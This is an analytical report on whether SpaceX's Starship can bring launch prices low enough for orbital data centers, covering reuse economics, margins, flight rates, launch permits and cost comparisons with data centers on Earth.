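Satellite analyst Tim Farrar is more pessimistic about a Starship without full reuse. In a note to clients quoted in *Starship’s path to reusability looks murky after SpaceX’s S-1* (2026), he says that a launch might cost as much as $100 million, or $1,000 per kilogram with a 100-tonne payload, and that the number of launches would depend on how fast SpaceX could build upper stages. At that cost, Starship might not be much cheaper than Falcon 9.

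Past a few dozen flights, more reuse saves little. For a $90 million Starship carrying 150 tonnes per flight, the cost of the vehicle comes to $600 per kilogram if it flies once, $60 over ten flights, $24 over 25 and $6 over 100. Going from 25 flights to 100 therefore saves only $18 per kilogram.

Forethought's total falls by $31 over the same range because Forethought also assumes that operations become cheaper. By 100 flights, operations cost $2 million, which is exactly what Forethought allows for propellant and ground operations, so nothing is left for refurbishment. If operations still cost $5 million, the cost at 100 flights would be $39 per kilogram.

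According to The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship*, SpaceX's public target for Starship is $10 to $100 per kilogram, assuming a vehicle that costs about $90 million can fly 100 times. On Forethought's figures, ten flights are enough to reach $100 per kilogram. Reaching $10 would require 200-tonne payloads and almost no refurbishment.

SpaceX's prospectus has a less ambitious target. The company aims to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99% from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram, to $185 or less. Forethought's estimates imply that flying each upper stage twice would be enough. If the $185 is SpaceX's own cost rather than its price, customers would pay considerably more.

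### From cost to price

With Google's 75% margin, a $60 cost means a price of $240. If SpaceX charged $200 instead, its margin would fall to 70%.

The higher costs in Forethought's table leave less room.

| Reuse | Cost to SpaceX per kg | Price at a 50% margin | Price at a 75% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster 10 times, upper stage once | $228 | $456 | $911 |
| Both 10 times | $93 | $187 | $373 |
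| Both 25 times | $51 | $101 | $203 |
| Both 50 times | $32 | $64 | $128 |
| Both 100 times | $19 | $39 | $77 |

With a 75% margin, each Starship would have to fly about 25 times to bring the price for customers down to around $200 per kilogram, but only ten times with a 50% margin.

The 75% margin is the highest estimate that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite, and other evidence suggests a lower figure. longyield puts Falcon 9's list price at about $74 million and the cost of one more flight on a well-used booster at under $28 million. That gives a margin of at least 62% before SpaceX's fixed costs.

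SpaceX's accounts give a rough check on launch margins. Without its spending on Starship's development, the space business would have made $2,347 million in 2025, or 57% of its $4,086 million revenue. The business also includes the Dragon capsules that carry astronauts and cargo, so this is not a pure launch margin. With a 57% margin, the price would be about $140 per kilogram using Google's cost figure, or $220 using Forethought's.

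These margins all come from Falcon, and SpaceX does not have to apply them to Starship. A company with little competition can charge as much as its customers would otherwise have to pay. Falcon 9 customers pay $2,700 to $3,000 per kilogram, according to The Next Web. If SpaceX spent $60 per kilogram on a Starship launch and charged $600, customers would still save about 80%, and SpaceX would keep 90% of the price.

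### The first published Starship price

SpaceX has not announced a general price for Starship, but Voyager Technologies, which is developing the Starlab space station, reported a price of $90 million in its annual report for "one launch at a future estimated launch date", according to Okafor (2026). NBC Connecticut's *Starlab, meet Starship* gives 2028 as the earliest date for that launch.

Okafor divides the price by a payload of 150 tonnes to get $600 per kilogram. At the current version's 100 tonnes, it would be $900. Both figures assume a full payload. Starlab is almost 8 meters wide, according to BB.LV's *How Elon Musk Ensured the Cheapest Space Flights* (2026). Voyager will pay more per kilogram if the station weighs less than the rocket can carry.

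The contract doesn't show what Starship costs SpaceX. If both stages fly ten times, Forethought's cost estimate of $14 million per flight would give SpaceX an 84% margin on a $90 million launch. If the upper stage flies only once, the cost rises to $41 million and the margin falls to 54%. If SpaceX loses both stages on the flight, the cost slightly exceeds the price. A company that didn't yet know how often it could reuse a Starship might sensibly charge close to the cost of a new one.

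The price fits Google's learning curve well. If SpaceX keeps its current pace, it will have launched about 12,000 tonnes in total by mid-2028, when the curve gives a price of about $600 per kilogram. But the match depends on the 150-tonne payload, and one space station contract is weak evidence of what a regular customer would pay for hundreds of flights.

New Space Economy points out that Musk's much lower figures are for SpaceX's own cost, not confirmed customer prices, and that Starship's cost per kilogram will remain unproven until SpaceX achieves full reuse and frequent flights.

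### What could lower the margin

The competitors that Google expects to reduce SpaceX's margin now launch far less mass than SpaceX does. SpaceX has launched more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit every year since 2023, according to its prospectus.

Blue Origin's New Glenn landed its first booster in November 2025. The rocket carries 45 tonnes, and an announced version that would carry more than 70 might fly in 2027. Blue Origin also studied reusing the upper stage but shelved the project in 2025, according to Forethought. China's Long March 9 is supposed to carry 150 tonnes and is not expected to fly before 2030 to 2033. Forethought judges that the closest competitors are three to five years behind on the main milestones.

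A rival can usually force SpaceX's price down only to about the rival's own cost. If Starship would cost nearly $200 per kilogram with a booster that never wears out and a disposable upper stage, a smaller rocket with the same design, such as New Glenn, would probably cost more. New Glenn might push Starship's price well below Falcon 9's, but competition is unlikely to bring it to $200 per kilogram unless another company can reuse both stages.

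Aviation Week's *New Calculus Emerges For Space Launch Economics* reports that rocket companies doubt surging competition will make launch prices collapse. They have an interest in saying so, but customers deciding whether to build a constellation will have to consider that they may be right.

SpaceX's plans could keep the price high even if its costs fall. Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026) quotes a warning to investors that SpaceX's growth strategy, including its plans for new Starlink satellites and orbital AI computing, depends on Starship. As long as flights are scarce, each one SpaceX sells is one it cannot use for those projects, so it will want a price that makes up for the lost profit.

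For the Starlink-like satellite in Google's calculation, the launched power price is about $240 per kilowatt per year if SpaceX launches its own satellites at a cost of $60 per kilogram, and about $970 if a customer pays SpaceX $240 per kilogram. An efficient American data center buying electricity at the average industrial price pays $840 per kilowatt per year, which is more than SpaceX's figure but less than the customer's.

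Forethought argues that SpaceX might accept losses on its first orbital data centers. Once Starship is fully reusable, SpaceX will probably be the only provider of cheap heavy launches for several years. It could use that time to build a supply chain and secure orbits before competitors have a comparable rocket. On that view, selling cheap launches to Google would help a rival while SpaceX's lead is most valuable.

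SpaceX already launches satellites for competitors. In May 2026 Musk wrote that it launches hundreds of them on "fair terms and pricing" and said that it would also rent computing to other AI companies, according to *Google in Talks With SpaceX, Others About Future Launches for Project Suncatcher* (McLaughlin, 2026). Falcon's record supports his claim that competitors can get launches. But fair pricing could mean only that Google pays as much as everyone else, which would still be well above SpaceX's cost.

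### Google as a customer and shareholder

On 12 May 2026 a Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had been "in discussions with SpaceX and others" about future Suncatcher launches. According to McLaughlin, Google gave no details of the talks or the prices discussed, and SpaceX did not respond. Talking to other launch companies may help Google negotiate, even if none of them can yet offer what SpaceX promises with Starship.

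Google's parent company, Alphabet, is also one of SpaceX's largest outside shareholders. It owned 6.11% of the company at the end of 2025, according to a Bloomberg report cited in TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?*. At SpaceX's November 2026 valuation of roughly $1.8 trillion, a stake of that size would be worth about $110 billion. However, SpaceX sold new shares when it went public, which will have reduced Alphabet's percentage.

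Alphabet's 6.11% stake in SpaceX gives it a reason to want SpaceX to succeed, but would not make Google's launches much cheaper. If Google paid $240 per kilogram for a launch that cost SpaceX $60, SpaceX would make $180. Alphabet's share of that profit would be about $11 before tax, much less than Google would save if SpaceX charged close to its cost.

### How the two methods fit together

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues conclude from both methods that customers could plausibly pay $200 per kilogram or less by the mid-2030s. The per-flight calculation supports the learning curve by showing where the savings could come from. Propellant costs so little that $200 is physically achievable, and SpaceX could reach that price without reusing each vehicle 100 times.

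But the learning curve depends on the total number of flights, with the price reaching $200 per kilogram after about 1,800, while the per-flight calculation depends on how many times each vehicle flies. Five Starships that flew ten times each would reach Google's ten-flight case after 50 flights in total, provided they carried 200 tonnes per flight and needed little refurbishment. If SpaceX instead threw away every upper stage, it would still be spending almost $200 per kilogram after 1,800 flights, unless it learned to build upper stages more cheaply.

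Cheaper production would reduce launch costs most when each vehicle flies only a few times. Forethought assumes a constant build cost of $90 million. Halving it would lower the ten-flight estimate from $93 to $63 per kilogram, but would save only $3 per kilogram at 100 flights, where the vehicle is a small part of the cost.

The two methods are also less independent than they seem. Both use a 200-tonne payload. With 100 tonnes, the learning curve would require twice as many flights, and Google's cost at ten flights would rise to nearly $120 per kilogram, so a customer would pay about $480 per kilogram at a 75% margin. Both methods also rely on Falcon's history, the learning curve for prices and the per-flight estimate for refurbishment costs, failure rates and margin.

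Most importantly, both methods assume that SpaceX passes its savings on to customers. The learning curve does this by projecting prices directly, and the per-flight method by capping the margin at 75%. Falcon 9's nearly unchanged list price is a reason to doubt that assumption.

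## Whether Starship can fly 180 times a year with 200 tonnes

Google's figure of 1,800 launches is based on a rocket that carries 200 tonnes and flies 180 times a year for a decade. By early December 2026, Starship had flown 15 times, and only the last two flights had delivered satellites to orbit.

### The first 15 flights

SpaceX launched Starship twice in 2023, four times in 2024, five times in 2025 and four times so far in 2026. The first 13 flights were suborbital, so the upper stage did not circle Earth. Several ended in explosions, and in 2025 SpaceX lost the upper stage on three flights in a row.

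Flight 12, on 22 May 2026, introduced the third version of the rocket, the first that SpaceX intends to use for regular cargo. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses American launches, investigated a mishap on that flight and closed the case by mid-July, according to Aviation Week's *SpaceX Gears Up For Starship Flight Test July 16* (2026). Flight 13 followed on 24 July. Spaceflight Now's *Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up mostly successful test flight* (2026) reports that the booster came down on target in the Gulf but hit the water hard.

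Starship first reached orbit on Flight 14, on 28 September, and released 26 Starlink V3 internet satellites. According to the SpaceX account reproduced in *SpaceX Report* (David, 2026), one of the booster's 33 engines and one of the upper stage's six shut down during the climb. The upper stage's other five engines burned longer to make up the lost thrust.

Starship's Flight 15 lifted off on 13 November and released another 26 satellites. About 22 hours after launch, the upper stage returned to Texas and the launch tower caught it in its mechanical arms, the first catch of an upper stage (Xinhua, *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower*, 2026). SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster too, but diverted it to a splashdown offshore. SpaceX said the booster's return burn had ended early because it was low on fuel (EconoTimes, *SpaceX Catches Starship as Flight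 15 Booster Diverts Offshore*, 2026).

SpaceX has caught a booster three times, on Flights 5, 7 and 8 (Smith, 2026, *Starship IFT-15 is in Orbit*). It flew two of those boosters again, on Flights 9 and 11. All three were older versions, and SpaceX has not yet caught a third-version booster. No upper stage has flown twice. Flight 16 will use a new booster and a new upper stage (Lausson, 2026, *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship devait marquer un tournant*), so the first test of upper-stage reuse will come later.

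### What Starship has lifted

SpaceX is designing the third version of Starship to carry 100 tonnes and the fourth to carry 200. The 26 satellites on each of the last two flights weighed much less. According to Particle News, SpaceX's prospectus says that Starship can carry about 60 Starlink V3s. If 60 fit within 100 tonnes, each weighs at most 1.7 tonnes and 26 weigh at most 43. The two flights together would have delivered no more than 87 tonnes, or about 0.02% of Google's 370,000.

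A light load is normal on a test flight and doesn't show that the rocket can't carry more. But SpaceX has missed its payload targets before. For years it advertised Starship as able to lift more than 100 tonnes, but the second version could carry only 35, according to Fortune (2026). Flight 15 is another reason for caution, because the booster ran low on fuel with less than half the target load on board. One flight is not enough to tell whether that was due to a fault or the booster has little fuel to spare.

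### What the dawn-dusk orbit costs in payload

Flight 14 went to an orbit only about 275 km high (Szondy, 2026, *Largest rocket ever built successfully enters orbit*). Google's satellites would fly at 650 km in a near-polar orbit, which takes more fuel to reach.

The rocket needs most of the extra fuel because of the orbit's direction. A rocket that heads due east from Starbase, SpaceX's launch site in Texas, gains about 0.42 km per second from Earth's rotation. A dawn-dusk orbit runs almost north to south and slightly westward, against the rotation. To reach one from the same latitude, the rocket must supply about 0.49 km per second more velocity than it would for a due-east launch.

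The rocket equation gives a rough idea of the cost. If the engines' exhaust leaves at 3.6 km per second, the mass that reaches orbit shrinks by a factor of

e^(−0.49 ÷ 3.6) = 0.87

That 13% loss comes entirely out of the cargo, because the upper stage can't get lighter. Suppose the stage weighs 150 tonnes with its landing fuel. With 100 tonnes of cargo, the total reaching orbit is 250 tonnes, and losing 13% of that leaves room for only about 68 tonnes of cargo. A fourth-version Starship that carries 200 tonnes to an easy orbit would carry about 155 tonnes to Google's orbit. At Google's implied price of $40 million a flight, that would cost about $260 per kilogram.

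Climbing from 275 km to 650 km takes a further 0.2 km per second of velocity change. The satellites could make this climb themselves with electric thrusters, which need little propellant but work slowly, so the chips would spend some of their useful life in transit.

Starship also can't launch directly into Google's planned orbit from Starbase. In the FAA's *Notice of Intent to Prepare a Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026), the permitted launch directions run from 40 to 115 degrees, where north is 0 and east is 90. Launching at 40 degrees gives the most tilted orbit, at about 55 degrees to the equator, but Google's orbit is tilted 98 degrees. Changing the tilt after launch would require a velocity change of more than 5 km per second, far more than Starship could manage. Google's satellites would have to launch from somewhere else, perhaps Florida, where Falcon 9 has flown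 south toward polar orbits since 2020.

### When the cargo bay fills first

Volume also limits what Starship can carry. SpaceX has long quoted about 1,000 cubic meters for the cargo bay, so a 200-tonne load has to average at least 200 kg per cubic meter, a fifth of the density of water. Folded solar panels and radiators can easily be less dense than that.

SpaceX's planned AI1 computing satellite has roughly 600 square meters of solar panels and up to 110 square meters of radiators. If each folded layer is 2 cm thick, the panels and radiators fill about 14 cubic meters per satellite, not counting the computers. Each satellite weighs an estimated 2.1 tonnes, so a 100-tonne load would be 47 satellites, with panels and radiators filling about 670 cubic meters. For a 200-tonne load of 95 satellites, they would fill about 1,350 cubic meters, which is more than Starship's payload bay can hold.

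The 2 cm is an assumption, and engineers may fold the panels more tightly. The fourth version will also be taller, but carrying twice the mass requires larger fuel tanks, which leave less of the added height for the cargo bay. Starship releases its Starlinks through a narrow slot in the side, so satellites also have to be flat unless SpaceX builds a larger door.

### From five flights a year to 180

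Flying 180 times a year means one flight every two days. The gaps between Starship's flights since May 2026 have been 63, 66 and 46 days. SpaceX is aiming for 16 December at the earliest for Flight 16, which would be the shortest gap yet at 33 days (Lausson, 2026, *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours*). Even at that pace, Starship would fly only 11 times a year.

Falcon 9 shows how quickly SpaceX can increase its launch rate. The rocket first flew in 2010 and made 31 flights in 2021. In 2025 it made 165 of the world's 320 launch attempts (Werner 2026, *SpaceX To Build Second Spaceport In Louisiana*). Its launch rate grew by about 52% a year over those four years, after a decade of slower progress, but the 2025 total was still short of 180.

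SpaceX's own targets are far higher than 180 flights a year. *Will Starship launch from foreign shores?* quotes a company statement that it is "targeting thousands of flights per year". Starlust's *Starbase Louisiana* reports that in August 2026 Musk forecast more than 30 launches a day by 2030, or over 10,000 a year. SpaceX's prospectus mentions up to a million tonnes a year, according to isstracker.pl's *Starship underpins SpaceXs growth ambitions*. At that rate SpaceX would launch Google's 370,000 tonnes in under five months.

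Since Starship won't fly 180 times in 2027, later years have to make up the difference. The next table spreads about 1,800 flights over 2027 to 2035 in two ways. In the first, SpaceX starts with 10 flights and flies 72% more each year. In the second, flights rise quickly and then level off. The last column shows Falcon 9's flights from 2017 to 2025, shifted forward by ten years.

| Year | Steady growth | Fast rise, then level | Falcon 9, ten years earlier |
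|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10 | 15 | 18 |
| 2028 | 17 | 45 | 20 |
| 2029 | 30 | 90 | 11 |
| 2030 | 51 | 150 | 25 |
| 2031 | 87 | 300 | 31 |
| 2032 | 150 | 300 | 60 |
| 2033 | 257 | 300 | 91 |
| 2034 | 441 | 300 | 132 |
| 2035 | 758 | 300 | 165 |
| Total | 1,801 | 1,800 | 553 |

The average of 180 flights a year understates the rate that SpaceX would need at the end. With steady growth, Starship has to fly more than twice a day in 2035, and two-thirds of all flights fall in the last two years. With the faster rise, it has to reach 150 flights in 2030 and then fly 300 times a year for five years, nearly double Falcon 9's annual record.

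Because the surge in flights comes late, a delay to Starship's fourth version would not reduce the total tonnage much, provided it eventually carries the full 200 tonnes. If Starship carries only 100 tonnes per flight through 2029, the total in the steady-growth case falls by less than 6,000 tonnes, which about 28 more flights of the fourth version would replace.

Delays in increasing the flight rate would raise the price more. If the steady-growth schedule slips by a year, SpaceX completes only about 1,040 flights by the end of 2035. On Google's learning curve, the mass carried on those flights would still bring the price down to about $240 per kilogram. If Starship repeated Falcon 9's flight record with 200 tonnes on every flight, it would deliver about 111,000 tonnes, and the price would fall to just under $300. So if the learning curve holds, falling far short of the 1,800 flights would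 raise the 2035 price by only about half.

In August 2026 Musk confirmed that SpaceX will wind down Falcon once Starship flies reliably several times a week, according to *SpaceX Introduces New Louisiana Starbase* (2026). Future Starlink launches from Florida will use Starship. These changes give Starship plenty of cargo and free engineers to work on it, but a long grounding would disrupt SpaceX more once Falcon is no longer available as a backup.

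### Heat shields and factories

How many Starships SpaceX needs depends on the turnaround, the time between one launch of a vehicle and its next:

vehicles in service = flights per year × turnaround in days ÷ 365

With a 30-day turnaround, 180 flights a year require about 15 upper stages and 15 boosters, and 300 flights require about 25 of each. A month between flights would therefore be enough if the vehicles last, although Musk would like Starship to fly again within hours.

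The heat shield is the main doubt, because replacing many tiles after each flight would lengthen the turnaround. In November 2026, SpaceX got its first upper stage that it could inspect after a full orbital flight, but it has not yet answered a question that Chris Quilty of the research firm Quilty Space raised months earlier. The Standard's *SpaceX spending on Starship tops 15 billion* quoted him as saying that SpaceX was getting really close, but "can they do it repeatedly?"

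SpaceX also has to build more vehicles if each one makes fewer flights. If each stage flies ten times, 180 flights a year use up 18 boosters and 18 upper stages, which have about 700 engines in total. If SpaceX has to throw away the upper stage after every flight, it needs 180 upper stages a year, and the total rises to about 1,670 engines.

SpaceX will have used five new rockets in about seven months for Flights 12 to 16, or roughly eight a year. If each rocket flew ten times, that output could support about 80 flights a year, so SpaceX would need to build a little over twice as many rockets to reach 180. Without upper-stage reuse, it would need to build more than 20 times as many upper stages. SpaceX built about 165 upper stages for Falcon 9 in 2025 because each flight uses a new one, but those are far smaller, with a single engine and no heat shield.

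### Launch sites and permits

SpaceX also needs permission to launch from each site. It is allowed 25 Starship launches a year from Starbase. On 29 January 2026, the FAA approved up to 44 from Launch Complex 39A at NASA's Kennedy Space Center in Florida, according to PolicyRisk. SpaceX has applied for an FAA license for up to 76 more from Space Launch Complex 37 at nearby Cape Canaveral, according to Bower (2026) in *Proposal*.

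| Site | Starship launches a year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Starbase, Texas | 25 | Authorized |
| Starbase, first phase of expansion | 100 | Under environmental review |
| Starbase, second phase | 456 | Under environmental review |
| Launch Complex 39A, Florida | 44 | Environmental approval, January 2026 |
| Space Launch Complex 37, Florida | 76 | License application, October 2026 |
| Vermilion Parish, Louisiana | Thousands | Announced, August 2026 |

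The current limit at Starbase and the two Florida figures add up to 145 launches a year, which is short of 180 even if SpaceX receives the license for Complex 37 and uses every launch. (NASASpaceflight's *FAA advances approval for up to 44 Starship launches from 39A* (2026) gives a total of 146.) The first phase at Starbase would raise the total to 220, and the second to 576. The fast-rise schedule would need the second phase or Louisiana by 2031, and the steady-growth schedule would outgrow Texas and Florida in 2035.

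The FAA's review of Starbase's last launch increase gives some idea of how long a review takes. The FAA published a draft for 25 launches a year in July 2024 and finished its assessment in April 2025. The larger proposal is at an earlier stage, with public comments on the scope of the review due by 7 December 2026, according to the FAA's *SpaceX Starship Super Heavy Project at the Boca Chica Launch Site*. Under the second phase, SpaceX could launch only from Monday to Friday, so 456 launches a year would average almost two per weekday.

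The US government wants to speed up launch permitting. A White House policy from August 2026 sets a goal of 1,000 launches and reentries a year by 2030, compared with 176 orbital launch attempts from American sites in 2025. The FAA has proposed letting officials waive requirements of 13 federal laws in launch licensing, including the Endangered Species Act and the Clean Water Act. Johnson (2026), in *The Launch Rate Is Going Up. Our Oversight Should Too*, opposes the change and notes that the agency's forecasts range from 500 to 10,000 launches a year. Permits could therefore come faster than they have so far, but accidents would still cause delays. A rocket scheduled to fly 180 times a year would miss about 30 flights during a two-month grounding.

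The permits matter more for Google than for the total number of launches, because Starbase can't launch directly into the dawn-dusk orbit. The two Florida sites would allow 120 launches a year. If SpaceX could send all of them south, each carrying 155 tonnes of computing satellites, it would deliver 18,600 tonnes a year. That is about 920 megawatts at Google's 20.3 kg per kilowatt, or 450 megawatts at the 41.4 kg per kilowatt of Harper's reference design.

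SpaceX would also have to get fuel and water to the pads. The FAA estimates that each launch takes 244 tanker trucks of natural gas and about a million gallons of water, according to Particle News. At that rate, 180 launches a year would take about 120 trucks of gas a day. Pipelines or a fuel plant at the launch site could replace the trucks, but SpaceX would have to build them first.

The planned site in Louisiana would have its own fuel plant and power station. SpaceX intends to spend $100 billion there on five launch complexes with two pads each, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *SpaceX Launches New Era of Commercial Spaceflight with $100 Billion Louisiana Campus*. Construction should start in 2027, and the first launch could come as early as 2029. The agency says the location allows a wide range of flight paths, which might include the near-polar ones that Starbase lacks.

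Musk expects more than 30 flights a day from Louisiana alone, or about three from each of the ten pads (Fortune, 2026). Google's projection requires far fewer. With 300 launches a year in the early 2030s, less than 3% of Musk's figure, the site could handle the whole fast-rise schedule by itself. Falcon 9 already averages about 55 launches a year from each of its three pads, so ten pads at half that rate would be nearly enough. Opening the site two or three years late would be a more serious problem than falling short of Musk's rate, because the schedule first reaches 300 flights in 2031.

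### Other heavy rockets

Blue Origin's partly reusable New Glenn is the closest American alternative. At the end of June 2026, the company was still preparing to return the rocket to flight, according to a headline in Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX to deploy first Starlink V3 satellites on suborbital Starship-Super Heavy flight* (2026). Averaging 50 flights a year from 2029 to 2035 would be an extraordinary increase for Blue Origin. At that rate, the planned version with a 70-tonne payload would launch about 24,500 tonnes over the period, or 7% of Google's total.

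China is developing two heavy rockets. Long March 10, which is meant to take astronauts to the Moon by 2030, should lift about 70 tonnes to low Earth orbit. Long March 9 is larger, and its designers plan to reuse the booster first and the whole rocket later. Even if Long March 9 started flying in 2031 and averaged 20 flights a year, carrying the planned 150 tonnes each time, it would launch only 15,000 tonnes by the end of 2035, about 4% of the total.

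Google could not use Chinese rockets anyway, because American export controls keep satellites with American components off them. Chinese companies could use them for their own orbital data centers. New Glenn could carry some of Google's satellites, but neither its cargo nor that of the Chinese rockets would count toward Google's 370,000 tonnes, because Google's learning curve tracks SpaceX's own experience. Nearly all of that mass therefore has to fly on Starship.

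## Whether orbit can match the full cost of a data center on Earth

Launch is only one of the cost differences between data centers in orbit and on Earth. Both need chips, which are usually the largest expense on the ground. A data center on Earth also needs land, a building, cooling equipment, electricity, staff, and a grid connection or its own power plant. An orbital data center has almost free power once it is running, but it needs solar arrays, radiators, a spacecraft to hold them, a launch, and more launches to replace whatever breaks.

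### One gigawatt for five years

Forethought added up both lists for one gigawatt of computing over five years, with three versions on Earth and three in orbit. Chips and other computer hardware cost $25.6 billion in each version, so the last column leaves them out.

| Scenario | Total (billions) | Without computers (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, solar with gas backup | $36.8 | $11.2 |
| Earth, grid power | $37.6 | $12.0 |
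| Earth, solar with batteries only | $42.5 | $16.9 |
| Orbit, launch at $250/kg | $48.2 | $22.6 |
| Orbit, launch at $100/kg | $35.0 | $9.4 |
| Orbit, launch at $50/kg | $30.3 | $4.7 |

An orbital data center costs more than all three versions on Earth if launch costs $250 per kilogram, and less than all three if launch costs $100. But at $100 it is only $1.8 billion cheaper than the version powered by solar with gas backup, and it would lose that advantage if everything in orbit except the computers cost 20% more than Forethought assumes.

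As the launch price falls across its orbital scenarios, Forethought also assumes hardware improvements that cheap launch would not cause. The servers weigh 17% less than terrestrial ones in the $100 scenario and 54% less in the $50 scenario, and the radiators are thinner and run warmer.

It is possible to separate the two effects, at least roughly. In the $250 scenario, the radiators weigh 5.7 kg per kilowatt and make up about 13% of the system's mass, so the whole system weighs about 44 kg per kilowatt. The same method gives about 35 kg for the $100 scenario. Forethought adds 38% to everything except the computers to allow for failures, so launching the heavier design costs about

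44,000,000 kg × $250 × 1.38 = $15.2 billion

That is two-thirds of the orbital data center's cost, excluding computers. If the same satellites flew at $100 per kilogram, the total would fall to about $39 billion, not $35 billion, and the orbital data center would still cost more than one on grid power. The next table keeps each design fixed and shows, to the nearest $5, the launch price at which its cost would match that of each terrestrial version.

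| Orbital design | Against solar and gas | Against grid power | Against solar and batteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier (44 kg per kilowatt) | $60 | $75 | $155 |
| Lighter (35 kg per kilowatt) | $140 | $155 | $255 |

Forethought's summary puts parity for orbit at around $100 per kilogram, which is a fair midpoint for the first two columns. But a company would need both the lighter hardware and the cheap rocket to be confident of reaching parity at that price.

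Cooling is one of orbit's advantages in the model. At $100 per kilogram, radiators account for about 2% of the total, or $0.7 billion, compared with roughly $3 billion for cooling on Earth. The orbital figure assumes radiators of a kind that nobody has flown. With a 1990s design like the International Space Station's, Forethought estimates that the cost would rise by $3.5 billion, making orbit more expensive than grid power again.

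### Power on its own

The same analysis gives two break-even launch prices for power alone, $250 and $50 per kilogram. For the first, Forethought works out what it takes to supply a steady kilowatt for five years. Starlink-type panels cost $1,198 and weigh 17.56 kg. On Earth, a solar plant with batteries and a gas turbine costs $5,590. The launch price that makes them equal is

($5,590 − $1,198) ÷ 17.56 kg = $250 per kilogram

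At a launch price of about $50 per kilogram, orbital solar would cost $25 to $45 per megawatt-hour, which Forethought says is cheaper than any source on Earth today. These figures exclude radiators and the rest of the spacecraft, so an orbital data center may still be too expensive even if launch is cheap enough to make its power cheap.

The $250 figure is also too favorable to orbit, because it counts the full purchase price of the terrestrial plant against the first five years. Solar panels and turbines on the ground last much longer than that, and Forethought's full model spreads terrestrial construction costs over 20 years. If the batteries last ten years and everything else lasts 20, the break-even launch price falls to about $40 per kilogram. Charging 8% interest on both sides raises it to about $80, because the terrestrial plant ties up money for longer. A company that needs power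 for only five years might accept the original comparison, but most power plant owners would expect to keep using the plant or sell it afterward.

### When chips fail

Chips fail often. Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 Nvidia chips, according to Forethought, which takes an annual chip failure rate of about 9% from Meta's experience. With no repairs, the share of computing lost after five years is

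1 − 0.91⁵ = 38%

When chips fail in orbit, the panels and radiators that served them go to waste, so Forethought's estimate for orbit includes the cost of 38% more of everything except the computers. It leaves out the cost of replacement chips, reasoning that an operator on Earth would have to buy them too.

The right allowance depends on what the operator needs. Because the chips fail gradually, the average loss over the five years is about 20%. Launching 25% more at the start would make up for that loss and deliver the same total computing. Guaranteeing full capacity on the last day would require launching 60% more. Forethought's 38% is a reasonable compromise.

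The failure rate is less certain. *To Boldly Go*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), reports that 3 to 6% of the chips in a cluster on Earth need human attention each year. At those rates, a satellite would lose 14 to 27% of its computing capacity in five years, and Forethought's $100 scenario would cost about $1 billion less.

A bigger problem is the assumption that operators in orbit and on Earth would buy the same number of chips. On Earth, a technician can often revive a server by replacing a cable or a power supply, and a chip that fails early may be under warranty. In orbit, the same fault can permanently disable a working chip. If an orbital operator had to buy 25% more chips to do the same work, the extra chips would cost $6.4 billion, more than the entire launch bill in the $100 scenario. Even a third of that extra cost would cancel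 orbit's advantage over the cheapest terrestrial version.

Radiation looks like a smaller problem, at least for the chips Google has tested. *The $200/kg Threshold* reports that the memory in Google's TPU began to malfunction at nearly three times the dose expected over five years, and that the chip kept working at 20 times the five-year dose. Google also estimates about one undetected error for every three million answers a model gives. That rate is tolerable for a chatbot, but in a long training run an undetected error can spoil hours of work.

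### Why other estimates disagree

In *The $200/kg Threshold*, Harper estimates parity at a launch cost of roughly $50 to $150 per kilogram. This range includes Forethought's $100 but doesn't confirm it, because Harper compares different costs. He compares launch plus his $8 million per megawatt for the spacecraft with a terrestrial building that costs $10 million to $14 million per megawatt. For his reference design of 41.4 tonnes per megawatt, the two costs are equal when launch costs $48 to $145 per kilogram.

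This comparison leaves out electricity, which makes Earth look cheaper, and the fact that a building outlasts a satellite, which makes orbit look cheaper. The second omission has the larger effect. If the building lasts 20 years, a five-year share of it costs $2.5 million to $3.5 million per megawatt. Five years of electricity at the average American industrial price adds about $4.2 million, for a total of $6.7 million to $7.7 million. Harper's figure for the spacecraft is $8 million, so orbit would cost more even if launch were free.

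Forethought's terrestrial data center costs more, at $12 million per megawatt with grid power, partly because that figure includes staff, maintenance and taxes. Harper's reference design would match that cost at a launch price of about $95 per kilogram. If the operator had to launch 38% more hardware to cover failures, the break-even price would drop to about $15, although this estimate counts some spares twice.

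The cost of the spacecraft explains most of this disagreement. Excluding launch and the allowance for failures, Forethought's totals imply about $3.3 million to $5.4 million per megawatt for the orbital hardware, well below Harper's $8 million.

Nishball and colleagues are far more pessimistic about today's hardware. They estimate that in a system of 16 Nvidia B300 chips in orbit in 2026, drawing 30.5 kilowatts, each chip would cost $8.64 an hour to own and run, compared with $2.37 on Earth. Adjusting for failures and radiation raises the estimates to $10.91 in orbit and $2.49 on Earth.

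The orbital system costs $4.1 million to build and launch, including $1.6 million for launch. The servers and their networking cost about $1 million, which leaves about $1.5 million for the spacecraft, or $49 million per megawatt, six times Harper's allowance. Even if launch were free, the satellite would cost nearly four times as much as the equivalent share of a data center on Earth, and Nishball and colleagues expect the satellite to last five years instead of 15.

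SemiAnalysis does not expect orbit to match the cost of a data center on Earth until about 2040, even assuming that launch costs eventually fall to around $250 per kilogram. Solar arrays and radiators would also have to become much cheaper. By the early 2030s, orbit could still be about 30% more expensive. SemiAnalysis sells the model behind these forecasts, but the forecasts do not make a strong case for orbit.

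| Estimate | Mass per kilowatt (kg) | Spacecraft cost per MW, without computers or launch | Life in orbit and on Earth (years) | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | 35 to 44 | $3.3 million to $5.4 million | 5 and 20 | About $100/kg |
| Harper | 41 | $8 million | Not included | $50 to $150/kg |
| Nishball and colleagues | 29 to 37 | $49 million in 2026 | 5 and 15 | About 2040 |

(The masses for Forethought and for Nishball and colleagues are inferences from their other figures, as are their spacecraft costs.)

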